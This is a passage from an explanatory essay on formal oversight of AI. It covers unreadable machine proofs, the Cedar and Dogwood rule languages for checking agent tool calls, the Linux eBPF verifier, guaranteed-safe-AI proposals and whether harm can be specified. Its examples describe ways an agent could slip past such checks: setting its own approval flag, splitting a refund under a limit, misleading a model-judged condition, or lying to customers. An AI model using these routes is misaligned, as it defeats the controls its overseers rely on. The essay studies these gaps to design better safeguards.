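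Still, this is evidence about errors caught, which the experiments on output formats didn't provide. The amount of human work needed for a proof is also falling. Category Labs spent four person-weeks in 2025 proving by hand that any transaction its system accepts can pay its fee, and now expects that AI agents could do more than 95% of such a proof.

### Proof without understanding

In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, discussed how AI is changing mathematical research. According to a summary from OpenAI (2026), they covered several topics, including the risk of relying too heavily on AI without understanding or checking its outputs.

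A formal proof validates a result but doesn't help people understand it. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, wrote of one OpenAI result: "Yes, there's a Lean proof. But that doesn't give me any understanding."

Yuen works on the question in quantum information that the proof addresses, and was just as unhappy with the prose version. It spent too long on routine preliminaries and introduced the main idea late in the paper, with no sign that it was important. So neither Lean nor ordinary English had given Yuen an understanding of the proof, though a few more prompts might have produced a better explanation.

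The companies concede much of this. OpenAI describes its October manuscripts as "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. OpenAI also promised, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, to fund workshops and conferences on major results produced by AI. Mathematicians wrote a companion paper to explain the geometry proof from May. Anthropic doesn't think formal proofs should replace readable ones, but expects formal proofs may be the only way for mathematicians to keep up with the number of new results.

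Long before AI, mathematicians also relied on proofs that nobody fully understood. The classification of finite simple groups, a central result in algebra, fills tens of thousands of pages, and according to Quanta Magazine no human had grasped all of it. The startup Axiom Math formalised it in November 2026 and found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable, that people had missed for years.

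A checked proof of the right statement is enough for an overseer deciding whether to run a program or rely on a theorem, but one investigating how a model arrived at an idea needs a record of the search. A Lean proof written the day after the discovery doesn't provide that record, and OpenAI has published little else that could. It released the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of its 372 October results. Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling those summaries "reasoning traces", because they are compressed accounts of the reasoning.

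## Restricted languages for the rules that AI agents must obey

An overseer can also leave a model's reasoning unrestricted and restrict only the language in which the rules for its actions are written. An AI agent acts through *tool calls*, which are requests to other programs, such as one that issues refunds or deletes files. A program can check each call against the rules.

### What Cedar leaves out

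Amazon Web Services developed Cedar, an open-source language for writing access-control rules, which set who may do what to which data. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that they wanted the language to be expressive, fast, safe to write and possible to analyze exactly, but that expressiveness conflicts with the other three aims.

A Cedar rule permits or forbids something. It can specify who is acting, what they are doing and what they are acting on, and it can add conditions. A request succeeds only if at least one `permit` rule matches it and no `forbid` rule does. Cedar therefore refuses any request that no rule matches, and the order of the rules makes no difference.

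The designers left out several features that programmers take for granted:

- Cedar has no general loops, so evaluating a rule always ends.
- A rule can't change any data or remember earlier requests.
- A rule can test whether someone belongs to a group, but it can't search a set for a member that meets some condition.
- A rule can multiply a number by a constant but not by another variable. It can't work out the total of an order from the price and the quantity, so the application has to supply the total.

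Rego, an alternative to Cedar, allows richer searches and recursive rules. It is based on Datalog, a language of if-then rules, and no program can always decide whether two Datalog programs are equivalent. Cutler and colleagues conclude that an analyser for Rego would be difficult to build. In their tests on three sample applications, Cedar decided requests 43 to 81 times faster than Rego.

### How a policy becomes a formula

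Evaluating a rule gives the result for a single request. To answer a question about every possible request, Cedar's *symbolic compiler* translates the whole policy into a formula in which each part of the request is an unknown. It passes the formula to an SMT solver, which extends a satisfiability solver to handle numbers, text and sets. The solver either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

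Groups were the hardest part to translate. In Cedar, groups can belong to other groups but never in a circle, so a rule that requires team A to be in team B and team B to be in team A can never match a request. Without this constraint, a solver will produce a circular pair of teams and report a false alarm. Adding the statement that no team is ever inside itself would rule out such pairs, but statements about every possible team make the problem undecidable, and the solver may then run out of time.

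The designers noticed that each policy refers to only a finite number of people and groups, so the compiler needs to state the constraints only for those. In the example, it adds that neither A nor B is inside itself, and that if A is in B and B is in A, then A is in A. The solver now finds the contradiction, even though the formula contains no statement about all teams.

Cutler and colleagues proved on paper that this method is sound and complete, and were still working on a computer-checked proof when they published. Translating and solving took 75 milliseconds on average in their examples. They also wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and compared it with the working software on random inputs, which uncovered nearly two dozen bugs even though Cedar is a small language.

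### Two rules for refunds

Suppose a shop has an agent that issues refunds under these two rules:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"IssueRefund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 500 };

permit (principal, action == Action::"IssueRefund", resource)
when { context.approved || context.faulty };
```

The first allows any refund of up to $500. The second, where `||` means "or", allows a refund of any size if a manager has approved it or the item is faulty. The owner wants to know whether a refund above $500 can ever pass without approval. The question becomes a formula:

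`(amount ≤ 500 or approved or faulty) and amount > 500 and not approved`

The last two conditions rule out the first two ways of getting a refund, which leaves the third. The solver might return a refund of $501 for a faulty item that nobody has approved. If the owner removes `|| context.faulty`, the formula becomes:

`(amount ≤ 500 or approved) and amount > 500 and not approved`

No values satisfy this, so no refund above $500 can pass without approval. The result covers all of the about 18 quintillion whole numbers that Cedar can represent, far more than a tester could try.

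The proof assumes that `approved` is true only when a manager has approved the refund. If the agent can fill in that field itself, the proof is still valid but the shop has no protection. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* similarly distinguishes a customer's status, which comes from a login token that the model can't alter, from the quantity of an order, which comes from the model's tool call. *NOMOS* (2026) describes an even narrower rule language, in which an agent's claim never counts as a fact. Each attempt also uses up a confirmation, so an agent that fails and tries again needs new approval.

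The agent could also refund $900 as two payments of $450. Each is under the limit, and Cedar judges each request separately.

### What happens when rules can look back

AWS created a second language, Dogwood, to deal with this problem. Its rules can refer to what an agent has already done, so a rule can limit total refunds in a day. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Cedar's analysis tools don't work on these rules, so AWS made Dogwood a separate language instead of extending Cedar.

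The loss matters because rules about sequences are easy to get wrong. Suppose an agent may transfer at most $5,000 in total and makes three simultaneous requests for $2,000 each. A rule that adds up *completed* transfers allows all three, because none has completed when the requests are checked. A rule that adds up *requested* transfers denies the third. The two rules differ by one word, and AWS's solver can't show which one is wrong. Customers can instead run a rule in a mode that records its decisions without enforcing them, as AWS's *Temporal policies* explains, but this tests the rule only on the sequences that happen to occur.

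Designers of description logics faced the same choice between a language that can express more and one in which more can be proved. AWS can at least offer both languages, so a customer with one rule that depends on history can keep the others in Cedar.

It is unclear how often agents need such rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) found that only 5 of 93 enforceable requirements in three agent benchmarks needed methods that track sequences of actions or flows of information. But InfoQ reports that the limits companies want tend to concern sequences of actions. The benchmarks may contain easier rules than the ones companies want.

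### Cedar in Amazon Bedrock

AWS made Cedar rules for agents generally available in March 2026 as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every call that passes through it against the rules, but doesn't check calls that take another route. The gateway also hides any tool that the rules would never allow the agent to use.

Administrators can write rules in English, which a language model translates into Cedar. Software then checks that the rules refer to real tools and fields, and the solver looks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or conflict. For example, it would catch a rule that requires a customer to have both gold and platinum status. It can also compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, the solver shows that a policy became looser when an author added a condition to an exception, even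 though the change looks stricter. The new version allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old one refused.

AWS says that these checks significantly improve the translations but gives no figures. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) give figures for their own system in *AutoCedar*. They had GPT-6-Luna write Cedar policies for 200 sets of requirements and compared each policy with a reference. When the model wrote the policies directly, 132 of the 200 (66%) permitted exactly the same requests as the reference.

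Their system raised this to 178 (89%). A model first turns each sentence of the requirements into a small condition, and a reviewer approves the conditions one at a time. The system uses them to calculate which requests the policy must allow and which it must refuse. The model then writes the policy, and the solver returns a counterexample whenever the policy breaks one of these limits.

Another 19 policies passed every check but were wrong because the limits they were checked against were wrong. In 17 cases, the limits required the policy to allow something that the reference denied. These are the most worrying translation errors, because the solver certifies a policy that grants access it shouldn't. The requirements were unusually explicit because a language model had written them from structured specifications, so real documents would probably produce more of these errors.

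One of the paper's examples shows why a solver can't find such errors. A musician wants the members of her band to be able to download her album. If the translation gives each user a role and checks for the role "band member", then members of *any* band can download it. The rule is consistent, refers to real fields and allows some requests but not others, so the formal text contains no sign of the mistake.

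*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tries to catch these errors by having a model describe each rule in English without seeing the original requirement, and then comparing the description with the requirement. This could expose the mistake about bands, but the comparison is another judgement in ordinary language. The paper also warns that a wrong assumption about the data can produce a rule that never matches anything and never reports an error. If the rule was meant to forbid an action, nobody may notice the mistake until the agent takes that action.

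### How much the rules cover, and what they block

Somebody has to state a requirement before anyone can translate it. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. In 61%, the designers gave the agent no safety requirements, and in another 24% they gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term.

For three benchmarks with more precise rules, the researchers judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74%. These were 17 of 18 for a voice assistant in a car, 42 of 51 for customer service and 34 of 57 for medical records. Most of the 93 needed only a simple check, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The remaining requirements concerned tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense.

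The 74% is probably too high for agents in general. The researchers chose two of the benchmarks because their rules were precise. They had language models write the medical rules, and at first asked for verifiable ones. All five benchmarks with precise general rules were for agents with a narrow job and a fixed set of tools.

When the rules were only in the prompt, these agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. When code checked the rules, those violations largely disappeared and the agents completed at least as many tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn from a refusal what went wrong and try a safer action.

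Automatically translated rules may do worse. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated the same medical policy into Cedar, added some rules from existing software, and applied the result to recorded agent runs. On harmless tasks, the rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record.

They present this as good coverage because the agents had broken the written policy, for instance by not asking for confirmation. But a single rule forbidding all changes would have scored 100%. The agents in the recordings couldn't react to a refusal, and the study didn't measure how many tasks they could still have finished. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off protection entirely if the rules are too strict.

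### Programs that Linux checks before it runs them

Cedar controls whether an agent may use a tool. If the tool runs programs that the agent has written, the overseer also needs to know what those programs will do. Linux has a similar problem with eBPF, which loads small programs into the kernel (the core of the operating system). A faulty program there could crash the machine, so a *verifier* inspects each program first and rejects any it can't prove safe.

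*SafeBPF* (2024) describes how the verifier works. The first pass rejects programs with unbounded loops, jumps to invalid places or too many instructions (more than 4,096 for ordinary users and a million for privileged ones). The second pass simulates the program and tracks what kind of value each register, or storage slot, holds. For example, adding two memory addresses doesn't give a meaningful address, so the verifier marks the result as a plain number and rejects the program if it later tries to use that number as an address to read memory.

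The limits ensure that the inspection ends, but the simulation is only approximate, so the verifier rejects any program that it can't show to be safe. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 cases in which developers of popular eBPF projects had to rewrite a safe program because the verifier rejected it. In 27 cases the developers had to split up a large program, and BMC, a program that speeds up a data cache, had to be split into seven pieces. The paper looked only at rejections, so it doesn't give the share of safe programs that the verifier rejects.

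Some rejections have little to do with what the developer wrote. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives the example of a correct program that adds one to a number. The verifier rejects the program when it is compiled without optimisation, because it cannot establish from the compiled code that a memory access is legitimate.

Improving the verifier can remove some of these rejections. The standard verifier rejects five safe test programs because they contain forbidden operations in branches that can never run. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) proposes a change that makes the verifier accept all five without altering its verdict on 5,563 other test configurations.

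The verifier has become more complex as its abilities have grown. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes a large body of code that changes with every release, in which a single logical error could let a dangerous program through. The complexity comes from having to work out why a program is safe. Proof-carrying code would leave that work to the programmer. That was a lot to ask of people writing network filters, but AI agents now write long formal proofs about compiled programs, so proof-carrying code may be a better model for programs that agents write.

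### Guaranteed safe AI and scalable formal oversight

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets out a family of approaches for obtaining similar guarantees for AI systems that act in the physical world. Each approach has three parts. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

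Suppose an AI system operates the gates of a dam. The world model describes how rainfall and the position of the gates change the water level. The specification requires the water to stay below the top of the dam. The verifier might then prove that, in the model, the chance of an overflow in any year is below one in a million.

The world model can be incomplete as long as it covers every effect that matters to the specification, and its assumptions should be cautious where possible. For example, the dam's designers could assume that any amount of rain might fall, up to twice the worst storm on record. If the guarantee holds for all those amounts, it doesn't depend on an accurate weather forecast.

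ARIA, a British government research agency, has a programme called Safeguarded AI with a similar aim. It is meant to provide quantitative guarantees for what AI systems produce, including code, chip designs, scientific models and control systems. Code and chip designs are much easier to specify than the behaviour of an AI system in the open world.

*Scalable formal oversight* is a newer and broader label for using formal methods to oversee AI systems. In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, von Hippel describes two versions. In one, a model writes a program and a proof that the program has the required properties. In the other, a monitor enforces access rules on the model's actions, as Cedar does. Von Hippel, who co-founded a company that translates informal requirements into formal ones, acknowledges that formal oversight won't stop a model from explaining how to make a chemical weapon and that it costs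 more than having no safeguards.

### Does a bounded domain make verification decidable?

Supporters of this kind of oversight sometimes argue that undecidability is a problem only in theory. They concede that no program can determine whether an arbitrary action will cause harm. But they say a real agent works in a bounded domain, such as banking or prescribing, with a finite number of rules, so a solver can always determine whether an action complies.

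Whether a single action obeys the rules is decidable, provided that the rules are in a suitable language and somebody supplies the facts. Having finitely many rules doesn't guarantee this. The systems that Harrison and colleagues proved undecidable also had finitely many commands, but these could keep creating new users and files. Cedar's analysis is decidable because its designers excluded certain constructs from the language and limited the analysis to one request at a time.

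A question about every *sequence* of actions is decidable if the number of possible situations is finite, but answering it may still be impractical. A system that tracks 200 yes-or-no facts can be in about 10⁶⁰ situations. That is far too many to examine one by one, although a good solver can sometimes find the answer without doing so.

The domain also has to stay bounded. If a banking agent may run any script it writes, the rules have to cover whatever the script does, and no program can decide for every script whether it obeys them. The overseer could ban scripts, restrict them as Linux does, or demand a proof for each one. Each option limits what the agent can do or adds to its work.

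The biggest gap in the argument is how to establish the facts that a rule depends on. If a rule forbids "harmful" actions, someone still has to judge which actions are harmful, just as someone has to judge which refusals are "unreasonable" under the refund policy. Confining the agent to one domain helps only if people can replace "harmful" with things a program can look up, such as the dose of a drug and the patient's weight.

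### Can anyone specify harm?

Critics doubt this replacement is possible for many of the things overseers care about most. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) strongly favours formal enforcement, but concedes that formal policy languages cannot express terms like "harmful" and "sensitive", which depend on context. It adds that nobody can directly check whether a formal policy matches its natural-language source, because the source is ambiguous.

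People don't apply these terms consistently either. Hong and colleagues tried to work out the privacy rules behind CRMArenaPro, a benchmark for sales agents. In one task, the agent should refuse to say whether recent discussions make a potential customer "qualified", because answering would violate privacy. In another, it should answer an almost identical question, so no single rule fits both tasks.

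Consent is difficult to check because a program can verify that a user pressed "confirm", but not that the user understood what would happen. Deception is also difficult, since it often involves no tool call. As Mondl and colleagues point out, Cedar can block an agent's actions but not what it says in conversation, so an agent that lies to a customer about a refund policy breaks no Cedar rule.

One reply from proponents is to replace a vague rule with a cruder one that a program can enforce. For example, Hong and colleagues suggest enforcing the instruction not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it by blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". The new rule is precise, but it also blocks compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

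Another approach is to leave the vague terms to a language model. In the policy language of *Sapien* (2026), most of a rule is formal, but a condition can also be an English phrase that the model judges. This is more flexible, and an auditor can at least see which decisions depended on the model's judgement. But the guarantee holds only if the model judges correctly, and someone who can mislead the model can get past the rule.

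A third reply, proposed by Miranda (2026) in *Asking the Right Question*, is that people should concentrate on checking the specification while the verifier checks the answer. That is sensible, but people may be bad at checking specifications, as the capture-the-flag experiment by Siu and colleagues suggested. They might do better with the system by Vatsa and colleagues, which has them approve small conditions one by one, each beside the sentence it came from. Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet tested it with human reviewers.

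Von Hippel replies more modestly that formal oversight solves some of the problems and that nobody has a better solution to those. This seems right for payment limits, access to records and memory safety, where people can specify exactly what they want. But it gives no reason to expect a formal definition of deception.

The objection about the physical world is separate, because it would apply even if everyone agreed on the specification. The verifier proves something about the world model, so the chance of a disaster at the dam has two parts:

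`chance of overflow ≤ chance that the model is wrong + chance of overflow if the model is right`

If a proof limits the chance of failure to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its model omits something important, such as debris jamming the gates, the total chance of failure can be as high as about 1%. Proving a limit of one in a billion would barely lower that. Even computers, which people design, have behaved in ways that a proof didn't cover, as the bug in Lean's runtime showed.

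*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows for this to some extent. A guarantee can rest on a set of world models and specifications instead of one, and cautious assumptions make it less likely that reality falls outside them all. But the more possibilities the verifier must cover, the more safe actions it will reject. For example, an operator who assumes that any gate may jam at any time might have to keep the reservoir half empty.
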